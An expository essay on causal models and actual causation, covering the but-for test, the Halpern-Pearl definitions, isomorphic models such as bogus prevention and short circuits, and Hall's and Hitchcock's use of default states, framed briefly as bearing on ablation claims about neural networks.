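# Isomorphic causal models, default states and the objectivity of ablation claims

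## Causal models and the definition of an actual cause

A causal model is a set of variables together with equations that specify how their values depend on one another. Two situations can share the same causal model while people judge that different things caused the outcome. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that a theory of causation must specify which states of a system are its defaults. Others reply that choosing better variables removes the conflict. The dispute affects what researchers can justifiably claim about a neural network after they replace one component's activation and see the output change.

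### Variables, equations and interventions

A variable can stand for anything that might have been one way or another, such as whether someone threw a rock or how high a flame is. A convenient example, a gas grill, comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). The knob has settings from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the gas level and the flame have the same range. The meat ends up somewhere between raw (0) and well done (3). The remaining variables are yes-or-no matters, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three structural equations link them:

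- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

A structural equation works in one direction. It gives the value of the variable on the left for every combination of values on the right, but it doesn't imply anything about how changing the left-hand variable would affect those on the right. For instance, lower air pressure brings down a barometer reading, but pushing up the needle doesn't raise the air pressure. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare the equals sign to an assignment statement in a programming language.

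Some variables (here the gas connection, the knob, the igniter and whether the meat is on) get their values from outside the model. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the equations then determine the values of all the others. With the gas on, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

To intervene on a variable is to set its value by outside means, overriding its usual equation and leaving every other equation alone. For example, someone might produce a low flame by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match, regardless of the knob and the igniter. In the model, "Flame = 1" replaces the equation for the flame. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because an intervention affects only variables downstream of it. We use a causal model to answer "what if" questions in the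 same way, by replacing the equations for the variables in question and solving the rest.

Equations of this kind hold regardless of what actually happens, so they do not identify an actual cause, meaning a particular event that caused a particular outcome. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, Jenn McDonald contrasts the general claim that erupting volcanoes cause ash clouds with the particular claim that the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD buried Pompeii. Halpern and Pearl similarly distinguish the tendency of lightning to cause forest fires from the question of whether arson caused the fire on a particular day in June 2000. They use this distinction to answer the charge that defining causes using causal models is circular. The model supplies background knowledge about what tends to produce what, and the definition combines this knowledge with the facts of the case to determine what caused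 a particular event.

The gap remains even when a model covers only a single occasion. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a window and breaks it, while Billy stands by with a rock in his hand. Billy's throw would have broken the window too, so in an accurate model the equation for the window's state includes what Billy does. Yet it would be odd to call his standing by a cause of the breakage. A definition of actual cause therefore has to combine the equations with the values the variables actually took.

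### Two failures of the but-for test

The obvious candidate is the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The idea goes back at least to David Hume. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test in civil liability cases. In a causal model, we apply the test by intervening on the candidate cause and checking whether the outcome changes. The test works when Suzy throws alone, because the window would have survived if she had not thrown.

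Now let Suzy and Billy throw at the same moment, with both rocks landing together and each heavy enough to do the job. This is symmetric overdetermination: two events occur together, each sufficient alone for the outcome. The equation is

- Shatters = Suzy throws or Billy throws

and all three variables have the value 1. Set Suzy's throw to 0, and Billy's rock still breaks the window. Set Billy's throw to 0, and Suzy's rock does. On the but-for test neither throw is a cause, although the window is broken and nothing else broke it.

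In cases of preemption, one event brings about the outcome and cuts off a backup that would otherwise have done so. The philosopher Ned Hall gives a compact example in his 2007 paper *Structural Equations and Causation*, using imaginary neurons that either fire (1) or stay silent (0):

- D = C
- B = A and not C
- E = B or D

Neurons A and C both fire. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. C also inhibits B, which A would otherwise have made fire. The actual values are therefore A = 1, C = 1, D = 1, B = 0 and E = 1. It seems clear that C caused E to fire and that A was only a backup. But if C had not fired, A would have made B fire, and B would have made E fire. C therefore fails the but-for test, because E would have fired without it. A also fails, which is correct, but this means that neither of the two initial neurons counts as a cause of E under the test.

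David Lewis, whose work from 1973 onwards shaped the modern debate, handled preemption by defining causation as a chain of but-for dependence. E depends on D, because if D is silenced while C fires, B also stays silent and E does not fire. D in turn depends on C, so C is a cause of E. But such chains also occur where there seems to be no causation. In an example that *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock 2001) takes from a draft by Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. Without the boulder the hiker would not have ducked, and without ducking the hiker would not have survived. Lewis's definition therefore makes the boulder's fall a cause of the survival, contrary to common sense.

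Hitchcock adds that the chain is easy to see in the boulder story but hard to find in a shooting where a second gunman stands ready as a backup, because one has to imagine the first gunman's bullet vanishing in mid-flight. If people judged causation by looking for chains, they would be missing the obvious chain while detecting the obscure one. A defender of Lewis could still insist that the boulder is a cause, but the chain is an unlikely explanation of why everyone blames the first gunman.

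### The stricter definition: other paths stay as they were

Hitchcock's alternative keeps the but-for test and applies it to one path at a time. A path is a sequence of variables, each of which appears in the equation for the next.

1. Choose a path from the candidate cause to the outcome.
2. Hold every variable that lies on some other path between the two at its actual value.
3. Change the candidate cause. If the outcome changes, the path is active, and the candidate is an actual cause.

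Other variables off the path can be ignored, because changing the candidate cause either does not affect them or affects them in ways that do not change the outcome. Hall discusses a definition of this kind under the name "H-account".

In the neuron example, two paths lead from C to E, one through D and one through B. To test the path through D, we hold B at its actual value, 0. If we then silence C, D falls silent, B stays silent because we are holding it fixed, and E does not fire, so C is a cause of E. The only path from A to E runs through B. Silencing A changes nothing, because B was already silent and D still fires and makes E fire, so A is not a cause of E. Both verdicts are intuitive, and we did not need to look for a chain to reach them. The definition also gives the right verdict on the boulder, which is not a cause of the hiker's survival. With the hiker's ducking held fixed, the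 hiker survives with or without the boulder. For the path through the ducking, there is no other intermediate variable to hold fixed, so removing the boulder again leaves the hiker alive.

The stricter definition fails on the simultaneous throws because, like the but-for test, it counts neither throw as a cause. A single path runs from each throw to the shattering, with no variables in between. If Suzy's throw is changed to 0 while Billy's keeps its actual value of 1, the window still breaks. The same is true with the roles reversed.

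How much this matters depends on how far one trusts intuitions about overdetermination. Lewis said that he had no clear ones and set the cases aside, and Hitchcock observes that if the result is a defect, Lewis's theory shares it. Most later writers have taken the result more seriously, with some reason, because a theory on which no one is responsible when two people each do enough to break a window is of little use in assigning responsibility. Hitchcock also sketches a weaker test that lets off-path variables take non-actual values, so long as the variables on the path, except possibly the candidate cause, keep their actual values. This test gives the desired answer for overdetermination, though he concedes that it is less intuitive and less well motivated than the original.

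### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl also allow non-actual values, and they warn explicitly that this can make non-causes count as causes. Suppose two fires are advancing on a house, and fire A destroys it before fire B arrives. The loss of the house depends on fire A if we suppose that nobody started fire B, but it also depends on fire B if we suppose that nobody started fire A, and fire B is not a cause. A definition that allows non-actual values must therefore restrict which ones count.

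Under their definition, an event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The event and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. There is some way of dividing the variables into a group Z, which contains the candidate cause and the variables that carry its influence to the outcome, and a group W of all the others, and there is some setting of W, actual or not, such that:
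   - (a) with W at that setting, some change to the candidate cause prevents the outcome;
   - (b) with the candidate cause at its actual value, the outcome still occurs when any or all of the variables in W take that setting, even if one also puts any of the variables in Z back to their actual values.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

In symbols, clause (a) is [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ, and clause (b) is [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z. Square brackets contain interventions, φ is the outcome, and z* stands for the actual values in Z. The non-actual setting that shows the dependence in clause (a) is called the witness. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, if striking a match caused a fire, striking a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

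Unlike the stricter definition, this one correctly counts each of the simultaneous throws as a cause. If we put Billy's throw in W and set it to 0, the window stays whole without Suzy's throw, which satisfies clause (a), and breaks with it, which satisfies clause (b). The same reasoning applies to Billy's throw.

In the neuron case, C is easily shown to be a cause by putting B in W and holding it at its actual value of 0, as in the stricter definition. Halpern and Pearl point out that clause (b) holds automatically whenever the variables in W keep their actual values, so any single event that passes the stricter test also passes theirs.

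The backup A can affect E only through B, and B responds to A only when C is silent, so any witness must set C to 0. It must also leave D silent, or E would fire whether or not A did. With C and D both silent, silencing A prevents E from firing, so clause (a) holds. But clause (b) requires that E still fire when A fires and B is returned to its actual value, which is silent. With B and D both silent, E does not fire, so clause (b) fails. No other division of the variables works, so A is not a cause. It is ruled out because its influence would have had to run through B, which never fired.

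Critics raised many counterexamples to the 2005 definition, as *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) recounts. Halpern responded in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) with a definition that again holds the other variables only at their actual values, but lets several candidate causes change together. Under this definition, when Suzy and Billy throw at once, the two throws together are the cause and each throw is only part of a cause, although Halpern suggests treating "part of a cause" as equivalent to "cause".

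### Verdicts relative to a model

All of these definitions deliver verdicts about a model, and the verdict can change when the model does. Halpern and Hitchcock show this with another version of the rock-throwing story, in which Suzy and Billy both throw at a bottle but Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Suppose that a modeller uses only the three variables from before, with the bottle shattering if either child throws. Under the 2005 definition both throws are causes. That is wrong about Billy, but it could hardly be otherwise, because this is the model of two simultaneous hits and contains no trace of which rock got there first. Two further variables put the missing fact in:

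- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws and not Suzy hits
- Shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Suzy's throw is still a cause. The natural way to try to show that Billy's throw is also a cause is to set Suzy's throw to 0. Clause (b) then requires the bottle to shatter even when "Billy hits" is returned to its actual value of 0, but the bottle does not shatter. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model can separate a real cause from a preempted one only if it has a variable whose value depends on which of them was the actual cause. They compare such a variable to evidence in court about which side a bullet entered the body from.

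Adding variables does not always improve a model. In the boulder story, Hitchcock considers adding a variable for the boulder's presence one metre from the hiker's head, when it is too late to duck. If we hold that variable at its actual value and remove the boulder's fall, the hiker does not duck and dies, so in the enlarged model the fall is a cause of the hiker's survival. Hitchcock rejects this model because it requires taking seriously a boulder that appears in front of someone's face without having fallen. Since an extra variable corrected the verdict about Billy but leads to the wrong one here, the number of variables does not settle which model to use.

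Halpern and Pearl regard this relativity as a feature of their approach, since it moves the argument to which model better represents what one wants to reason about. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and interventions can in principle check those equations. After a car crash, for example, a traffic engineer may point to the design of the road and a sociologist to the pub nearby, and each can build an accurate model that supports the claim. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that judgments of actual causation are to that extent subjective too, which many philosophers of causation would resist.

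A causal model is apt if it is accurate and its variables are suitable for judging what caused what in the situation. McDonald treats a theory of actual causation as having two main parts, a "recipe" for reading causes off a model and an account of aptness, together with a decision about how many apt models must agree. Hitchcock requires only one apt model in which the recipe finds a cause, so he has to exclude every model in which it finds a cause where there is none. McDonald reads Hall as requiring all apt models to agree, so Hall has to exclude every model in which the recipe misses a real cause. Both approaches therefore depend heavily on the account of aptness, most of all when two situations seem to differ in what caused what but have isomorphic apt models, which are identical except for the names of their variables and values.

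## How two situations with the same model can differ in what causes what

Two causal models, taken together with the actual values of their variables, are isomorphic if there is a one-to-one pairing between their variables, and a one-to-one pairing between the values of each variable and those of its partner, such that:

1. translating an equation of the first model, name by name and value by value, always gives the equation for the partner variable in the second;
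2. the actual value of each variable translates into the actual value of its partner.

Let h(X) be the partner of X, and let g translate values. If the first model has X = f(Y, Z), the second must have h(X) = f′(h(Y), h(Z)), where f′(g(y), g(z)) = g(f(y, z)) for every y and z. If the actual value of X is x, the actual value of h(X) must be g(x).

The numbers that stand for values are only labels. The same oven temperature has different numbers in Fahrenheit and Celsius. We can translate the values of a yes-or-no variable in only two ways, by keeping 1 and 0 as they are or by swapping them. For example, if an assassin does nothing, we can write either "Poisons = 0" or "Refrains = 1".

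The second condition rules out some matches that the first allows. Suppose one forest is so dry that either lightning or a dropped match would start a fire, and another is so wet that it takes both. Swapping 1 and 0 for every variable turns "and" into "or", so the two forests meet the first condition. But if lightning strikes, someone drops a match and the trees burn in each forest, every variable has the value 1 in both. The swap turns the wet forest's values into 0s, so the models are not isomorphic. This is the right result, because without the lightning the fire would not have started in the wet forest but would have started in the dry one.

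### An antidote to a poison that was never there

An assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last minute not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee anyway, which would have neutralised any poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Christopher Hitchcock gives this example in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007), basing it on one in Eric Hiddleston's *Causal Powers* (2005).

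Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, expects most people to deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. He cites no survey, but the judgment is easy to share, since the coffee was safe before the bodyguard touched it. Such cases are called bogus prevention, in which a definition of causation wrongly counts a safeguard against a threat that never existed as a cause of safety.

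Let R be 1 if the assassin refrains and B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote. The victim dies only if there is poison and no antidote, so

- Survives = R or B

and all three variables have the value 1. Pair R with Suzy's throw, B with Billy's throw and survival with shattering, and the result is the model of the simultaneous throws. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, also write the antidote case with a variable A that is 1 if the assassin does put in the poison, which gives "Survives = not A, or B". This looks less like the rock-throwing equation, but swapping the two values of A brings back the first version.

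The 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition counts each throw as a cause of the shattering. It counts the antidote as a cause of the survival for the same reason:

- The bodyguard did add the antidote and the victim did survive.
- Put R in the group W of off-path variables and set it to 0, so that the assassin poisons the coffee. Without the antidote the victim now dies, which satisfies clause (a).
- With the antidote the victim survives, whether R is 0 or goes back to 1. This satisfies clause (b).
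- The cause is a single event, so it contains nothing superfluous.

The witness is a situation in which the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard does nothing. It corresponds exactly to the witness for Billy's throw, in which neither child throws.

Hitchcock's stricter definition gives the intuitive answer that the antidote is not a cause of the victim's survival, because with the assassin's restraint held at its actual value, the victim survives with or without the antidote. But it also implies, counterintuitively, that neither of the simultaneous throws is a cause. Halpern's 2015 revision doesn't separate the cases either. It makes the assassin's restraint and the antidote jointly the cause of the survival, so the antidote, like each throw, is "part of a cause". If being part of a cause amounts to being a cause, as Halpern suggests, the antidote again counts as a cause, which is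 the problem of bogus prevention.

### Why no refinement of the definition helps

The same problem affects any definition of actual causation, however elaborate, that uses only a model's equations and its actual values. Applying such a definition might involve intervening on variables, holding others fixed, searching for a witness or counting witnesses. Each of these operations on one model has an exact counterpart in any isomorphic model, with a corresponding result. So if X = x is a cause of an outcome in the first model, its counterpart must be a cause of the corresponding outcome in the second. Halpern draws this conclusion from the antidote and forest fire examples. Definitions that give degrees of causation instead of a yes or no have the same limit, because the degrees will also match.

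A modeller could try to tell the two cases apart by giving the numerals a fixed meaning, for example by always writing 0 for doing nothing and 1 for doing something. The assassin's restraint would then be a 0 and Suzy's throw a 1, and the definition could treat them differently. But the numerals would now encode a fact that the equations leave out, namely which state counts as doing nothing. This adds information to the model, and it would be clearer to add it openly.

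Isomorphism can cause trouble within a single situation as well. Suppose that the weather is hot, a neighbour fails to water a homeowner's flowers, and the flowers die:

- Flowers die = Hot and Not watered

Swapping the heat and neighbour variables on the right of the equation leaves the equation and the actual values unchanged, so the model is isomorphic to itself under the swap. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore count either both or neither as causes. But Halpern and Hitchcock point out that some philosophers regard the heat, but not the neighbour's failure to act, as a cause. Others count such failures as causes, so this example is less clear-cut than the antidote example.

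The final version of Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition let a modeller exclude "unreasonable" contingencies, which would rule out the poisoned coffee. Halpern later objected that it isn't always clear which contingencies are unreasonable, and that no list of allowed contingencies can work if it is drawn up independently of the actual situation. His example is a hospital with 100 doctors, where doctor 1 is assigned to treat a patient called Billy and forgets. We want to say that doctor 1's omission caused Billy to stay ill and that doctor 2's did not. If the list excludes the possibility that doctor 2 is assigned to Billy and treats him, doctor 2's omission could not count as a cause even on a day when she was assigned to him and forgot. If the list allows that possibility, her omission counts as a cause even when doctor 1 was the one assigned.

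### A safeguard that sets off the threat

The stricter definition escapes bogus prevention by giving up on overdetermination, about which Lewis had no clear intuitions anyway. But the conflict also arises without overdetermination. In a second pair of cases, the twin is ordinary preemption, which the stricter definition was designed to handle.

In the preemption story, an assassin poisons a drink, and a backup would have done so if the assassin had not. The victim dies. With A for the assassin's poisoning and B for the backup's,

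- B = not A
- Dies = A or B

and the actual values are A = 1, B = 0 and Dies = 1. The assassin's poisoning is plainly a cause of the death.

In the other story, two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled an assassination. (In Halpern's telling, the aim is to get one of them promoted.) The first puts an antidote in the drink. The second waits until the antidote is safely in and then adds the poison, which he would not have done otherwise. The victim drinks the harmless mixture and lives. With A for the antidote and P for the poison,

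- P = A
- Survives = A or not P

and all three variables have the value 1. Now replace P with N = 1 - P, which is 1 when there is no poison. The equations become N = not A and Survives = A or N, with A = 1, N = 0 and Survives = 1. These are the equations and actual values of the preemption story, with the absence of poison in the place of the backup's poisoning and survival in the place of death.

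Most people, "although by no means all" in Halpern and Hitchcock's words, judge that the antidote did not cause the victim to survive, since adding it created the only danger. The stricter definition must still count the antidote as a cause, because the victim dies if we hold the poison at its actual value and take away the antidote. The 2005 definition gives the same verdict with the same witness. Hitchcock labelled the case "CH", for "counterexample to Hitchcock".

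The bodyguards' story resembles that of the boulder and the hiker, where a threat and the response to it also cancel out, and where the stricter definition gave the right answer. The equations of the two stories match after renaming the variables, but the actual values differ. The candidate cause in the boulder story is the threat, which is actually present, while in the bodyguards' story it is the remedy. Removing the boulder while the hiker still ducks harms no one, but removing the antidote while the poison stays is fatal.

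### The same pattern in neurons

The neuron diagrams that Ned Hall uses avoid the moral judgments that examples about poison and conspiracies might bring into a question about causation. He calls cases in which an event both creates a threat and cancels it "short circuits". He matches one neuron diagram with another by swapping the values of three neurons, D, F and G. The following pair has the same feature, but its wiring is simplified and does not copy his figures 12 and 14.

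In the first diagram, C fires and makes B fire, B makes G fire, and G makes E fire. C also inhibits D, which receives steady stimulation from outside and would otherwise fire. If D fired, it would make F fire, and F would make G fire. This is a case of preemption, because C is a cause of E through B and also cuts off the backup route through D and F.

In the second diagram, E receives the steady stimulation and fires unless G inhibits it. C fires and makes both B and D fire. D makes F fire, and F would make G fire, but B inhibits G. C therefore starts a threat to E along one route and blocks it along the other. E still fires, as it would have if C had not fired, and it seems wrong to call C a cause of E's firing.

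We can compare the models by substituting D* = 1 - D, F* = 1 - F and G* = 1 - G in the second. This is straightforward except for G, which fires in the second diagram when F fires and B does not. G is therefore silent when F is silent or B fires, so G* = B or F*.

| | Preemption | Short circuit | Short circuit after the substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B = C | B = C | B = C |
| D | D = not C | D = C | D* = not C |
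| F | F = D | F = D | F* = D* |
| G | G = B or F | G = F and not B | G* = B or F* |
| E | E = G | E = not G | E = G* |
| Actual values of C, B, D, F, G, E | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The first and last columns are the same except for the asterisks, so any definition based on the equations and actual values that correctly makes C a cause of E in the first diagram must also make C a cause of E in the second. Both the stricter definition and the 2005 definition do this. If we hold D and F at their actual values and silence C, E falls silent in both diagrams. In the first, this happens because nothing stimulates G. In the second, nothing inhibits G, so G fires and silences E.

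Both models leave out the source of the steady stimulation and assume its effect in their equations, much as a model of a forest fire usually assumes that oxygen is present. If we added a variable for the source, the models would no longer be isomorphic, because switching the source off would silence E in the second diagram but not in the first. But with the source held on, C would still count as a cause in both under the test just described. So a richer model can remove an isomorphism without correcting the wrong verdict that made it a problem.

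### Which premise to give up

Each pair of cases yields an argument with four premises that cannot all be true:

1. The verdicts differ. In one situation the candidate is a cause of the outcome, and in the other its counterpart is not.
2. Both models are apt.
3. The labels on variables and values carry no causal information.
4. An apt model together with its actual values settles what caused what.

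The second and fourth premises imply that each model determines the causal facts of its own situation. The third implies that isomorphic models determine them in the same way. The two situations therefore cannot differ in what causes what, which contradicts the first premise.

Hall, Halpern and Hitchcock all give up the fourth. They think a model must include something more to determine what caused what, but they disagree about what. In *Structural Equations and Causation*, Hall (2007) adds a distinction between the default states of an object or system and deviations from them. He considers the lack of this distinction the most philosophically interesting problem with the standard approaches. Halpern and Hitchcock instead add a ranking of possible situations from more to less normal. This doesn't change the equations, so the answers to "what if" questions stay the same.

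Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer reject the second premise, holding that at least one of the models is a poor choice. This has some appeal in the first pair, because the model of the antidote case has no variable for whether any poison was neutralised, and a good description would surely mention that none was. A similar omission is harder to find in the bodyguards' story, where the drink contained poison and the antidote neutralised it.

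One could also give up only the first premise, for example by insisting that the antidote is a cause, but one seldom worth mentioning. People do overlook causes for that reason, as when they say that a match caused a fire and leave out the oxygen. Lewis called this "invidious discrimination" and thought a theory of causation could ignore it. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the considerations people use to select "the" cause also help determine what counts as an actual cause. Whichever side is right about the match, the comparison gives little support to calling the bogus antidote a cause. People reminded of the oxygen will admit that the fire would not have started without it, but reminding them that the victim would have survived without the antidote makes the antidote look less like a cause.

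The other way to give up the first premise is to deny that the apparently clear cause is a cause. This is tolerable for simultaneous throws, and the stricter definition already requires it. For preemption, it would mean that an assassin who poisoned a drink did not cause the drinker's death, merely because a backup was ready, and few people would accept that. Anyone who wants to keep the other three premises is better off conceding that the conspirators' antidote saved the victim from a danger that the antidote itself triggered. This concession is not absurd, since not everyone rejects that verdict, but it has to extend to every case with the same structure, including the second neuron diagram.

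For readers who do not share his verdicts, Hall has a weaker premise, that the two situations differ causally in some way, even if both contain a cause. Suppose someone grants the antidote a minor role in the survival, smaller than the role Billy's throw has in the shattering. A definition that uses only the equations and actual values is still wrong, because it must assign the antidote and the throw exactly the same role. Rejecting the weaker premise means holding that the situations are causally alike in every respect, which is much harder to believe than that the antidote is a cause.

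The weaker fallback premise lets the two situations differ more, which makes it easier for a critic to say that the models left the difference out. Two rocks hit the window, whereas the antidote never met any poison, and anyone can accept that this is a causal difference without a theory of defaults. By itself, the weaker premise shows that the equations and actual values of these particular models are not enough to determine what causes what, but not that the missing information is about defaults.

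## Hall's answer: default states of a system

Hall concludes that what causes what depends on both the intrinsic nature of the states involved and the pattern of dependence between them. The equations for a neuron diagram leave out the difference between firing and silence. Hall thinks our causal judgments reflect this difference, so a theory of causation has to include it.

### What a system does when nothing acts on it

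A default state of a system is one it would be in if nothing acted on it. Every other state is deviant. An unstimulated neuron is dormant, so dormancy is its default and firing is a deviation. A light switch stays in whichever position it is in, up or down, until something flips it, so staying put is its default and flipping is a deviation. A Newtonian particle likewise keeps its velocity until a force changes it. A deviant state need not be rare or wrong. If an outside source keeps a neuron firing day and night, the neuron is in a deviant state the whole time.

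Maudlin (2004) had already traced causal judgments to a distinction of this kind in *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, starting from the form of Newton's laws. The first law describes how a body moves if no force acts on it, and the second describes how a force changes that motion. Maudlin calls laws "quasi-Newtonian" if they divide in this way into inertial laws and laws of deviation. When people think of a situation in these terms, an effect is typically a departure from inertial behaviour, and its cause is the factor that produces the departure under the laws of deviation. Most everyday examples are far from physics. For instance, we expect a living body to go on living, so we look for a cause only when it dies.

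Maudlin concludes, more radically than Hall, that causal judgments do not depend on counterfactuals at all. He argues that the two are connected only because both depend on laws. Suppose a particle P is at rest and then starts to move, forces act only over tiny distances, and only one other particle, Q, came close enough to exert one. Then Q caused P to move. Now suppose the surrounding space is full of devices that monitor Q's path, each ready to launch a replacement if Q strays. We no longer know whether P would have moved without Q, but we still know just as well that Q moved it.

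The example shows that people can identify a cause without knowing what would have happened in its absence. It is weaker evidence against counterfactual analyses in general, because P would have stayed at rest if Q had missed it and none of the devices had fired. Maudlin accepts this counterfactual, but objects that we must already know a good deal about causes to know that we should hold the devices fixed. Hall can partly answer this objection by appealing to default states. The devices stay idle when left alone, so he can consider a situation in which they are idle without first identifying them as alternative causes.

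### The reduction account

Hall builds defaults into a definition of actual cause, which he calls the "reduction" account. To find out whether C caused E, where both occurred:

1. Apply the but-for test to the actual situation. If E would not have occurred without C, C is a cause of E.
2. Otherwise, construct a variant of the situation by changing some of the starting conditions and letting the equations determine the rest.
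3. Discard the variant unless C and E both still occur in it and every variable has either its actual value or its default value.
4. Apply the but-for test to the variant. If E depends on C there, C is a cause of E in the actual situation. If no permitted variant shows such dependence, C is not a cause.

The name comes from the third step, which allows a variant to differ from the actual situation only by returning deviant variables to their defaults. The variant therefore contains less of what actually happened and no new deviations. The 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition also relies on dependence in non-actual situations, but it has no such restriction on which states may appear there.

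In the five-neuron case of preemption, C makes E fire through D and prevents the backup A from doing so through B. If we silence A, every other neuron does what it actually did, and E now depends on C, so C is a cause. To show that A is a cause, we would have to silence C. But then B fires, although it was actually silent and silence is its default. This variant is not allowed, so A is not a cause.

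The account also distinguishes the simultaneous throws from the unnecessary antidote, even though their models are isomorphic. Suzy's throw is a cause because we can return Billy to his default of not throwing, and the window then breaks only if Suzy throws. In the antidote case, the corresponding change would put poison in the coffee. But the coffee actually contained no poison, which is also its default state, so no permitted variant contains any. The victim's survival therefore never depends on the antidote, and the antidote is not a cause of it.

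Switches are another kind of case that gives trouble to the stricter definition, the one that holds off-path variables at their actual values. An engineer flips a switch, and a train goes down the right-hand track instead of the left-hand one. The tracks join up again further on, and the train reaches the station just as it would have done anyway. Let T be 1 if a train comes and F be 1 if the engineer flips the switch:

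- Left = T and not F
- Right = T and F
- Arrives = Left or Right

If we hold the left-hand track at its actual state, empty, and undo the flip, the train vanishes and does not arrive. The stricter definition therefore counts the flip as a cause of the arrival, which seems wrong. The reduction account doesn't count it as a cause, because the arrival doesn't depend on the flip in the actual situation, and the only other starting condition is the train, without which nothing arrives.

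### The neuron that decides the matter

Figures 12 and 14 in Hall's paper show the isomorphic pair of a preemption and a short circuit. His account distinguishes them by the neuron he labels G. A simpler pair shows how one neuron can do this. Unlike the earlier simplified diagrams, this pair has a second starting neuron, A, which can be varied while C keeps firing.

| | Preemption | Short circuit |
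|---|---|---|
| G | G = A | G = not A |
| D | D = G and not C | D = G or C |
| B | B = C | B = C |
| E | E = B or D | E = B or not D |
| Actual values of A, C, G, D, B, E | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |

In the preemption, A starts a backup process through G and D, and C cuts it off while making E fire through B. In the short circuit, steady outside stimulation would make both G and E fire, but A inhibits G. C triggers D, which threatens to stop E from firing, but C also protects E from D through B. If C had been silent, D would have been silent too and E would have fired anyway. Swapping the two values of G and of D turns the second column into the first.

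To show that C is a cause in the preemption case, we silence A. G then falls silent, which is its default, and E depends on C. The same change to A in the short circuit also makes E depend on C, because G now fires and threatens E through D whether or not C fires. But G was actually silent, its default state, so this variant contains a threat that the actual situation did not, and the third step excludes it. No other variant qualifies, so C is not a cause. The definition gives different results for isomorphic models because "silent" and "firing" are no longer interchangeable labels.

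Hall wants these verdicts, but they depend on which starting conditions count as deviant. In the story of the assassin with a backup, the poisoning counts as a cause only if the model includes something like the backup's readiness and not being ready is the default. The test gives little support for that default, because a person who has decided to poison a drink will presumably stay resolved if nothing acts on him.

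The verdict on the railway switch can change for a similar reason. Suppose the left-hand track stays open only while a signalman holds down a lever. Letting go is plausibly his default, and if he let go, the train could arrive only by the right-hand track. The flip would then be a cause of the arrival, although it is hard to see why the signalman's effort should matter when the train never used the left-hand track. In *Structural Equations and Causation: Six Counterexamples*, Hitchcock (2009) answered Hall's critique of the existing definitions and offered counterexamples to Hall's new one.

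### Defaults as a test of whether the story is complete

One can accept the distinction without accepting the reduction account. In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) uses defaults to work out when the but-for test is reliable. He calls the set of all variables on any path from the candidate cause to the outcome a causal network. A network is self-contained if, with everything outside it at its actual value, each variable in it takes a default value whenever the variables in the network that directly affect it do. The idea is that defaults alone should not produce a deviation, so if they seem to, something outside the network must be responsible.

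Hitchcock proposes that in a self-contained network, passing the but-for test is necessary and sufficient for causation. When a bodyguard withholds an antidote from a poisoned victim, the network from the bodyguard to the death isn't self-contained, because in it a default (no antidote) leads to a deviation (death). The poison, which explains the death, lies outside the network. The death depends on the bodyguard's inaction, but Hitchcock calls this dependence "parasitic" and leaves open whether it is causation.

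Hitchcock's criterion also separates both of the earlier pairs of stories. The network from the bogus antidote to the victim's survival is self-contained, because without poison a victim who gets no antidote stays alive. The survival doesn't depend on the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause. The same holds for the two bodyguards who stage a foiled assassination, because if the first does nothing, the second does nothing and the victim lives. In the other story of each pair, the simultaneous throws and the assassin with a backup, the network is not self-contained. If Suzy doesn't throw, the window still breaks because Billy throws, and if the first assassin does nothing, the second poisons the victim. Hitchcock's principle doesn't apply to such cases, so he uses more elaborate definitions for them.

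Hitchcock's approach is less ambitious than the reduction account, which is supposed to cover every case, but it avoids some of that account's difficulties. He only needs the poisoning to be deviant, which is much easier to accept, and does not have to decide whether a backup's resolve is a default.

Defaults are still in use. In the theory Gallow develops in *How to trace a causal process* (2023), the rules for tracing a process depend on a prior distinction between default states and departures from them. One of his examples is the Cuban missile crisis, where most people would say that peace held despite the missiles, not because of them.

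### What the test takes for granted

Hall makes three concessions about his test. The first is that it already uses a causal notion, because to act on something is to have some causal influence on it. The test therefore cannot be part of a definition of causation in wholly non-causal terms. This matters less if the aim is to explain how judgments about actual causes work, since Halpern and Pearl's reply to the charge of circularity applies here too. How a neuron behaves when left alone is background knowledge, which does not settle what made it fire on a particular occasion.

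Hall's second concession is that defaults can change with the circumstances. In Hitchcock's example, the default for the victim of a poisoning is to be alive at the end of the story, but in the story of Jesus raising Lazarus, the default is for Lazarus to stay dead. The default in each story is the state the person started in, so two people can be in the same state even though it is a default for only one of them. This puts some pressure on Hall's talk of the intrinsic nature of states, because whether being dead is default or deviant depends on what came before.

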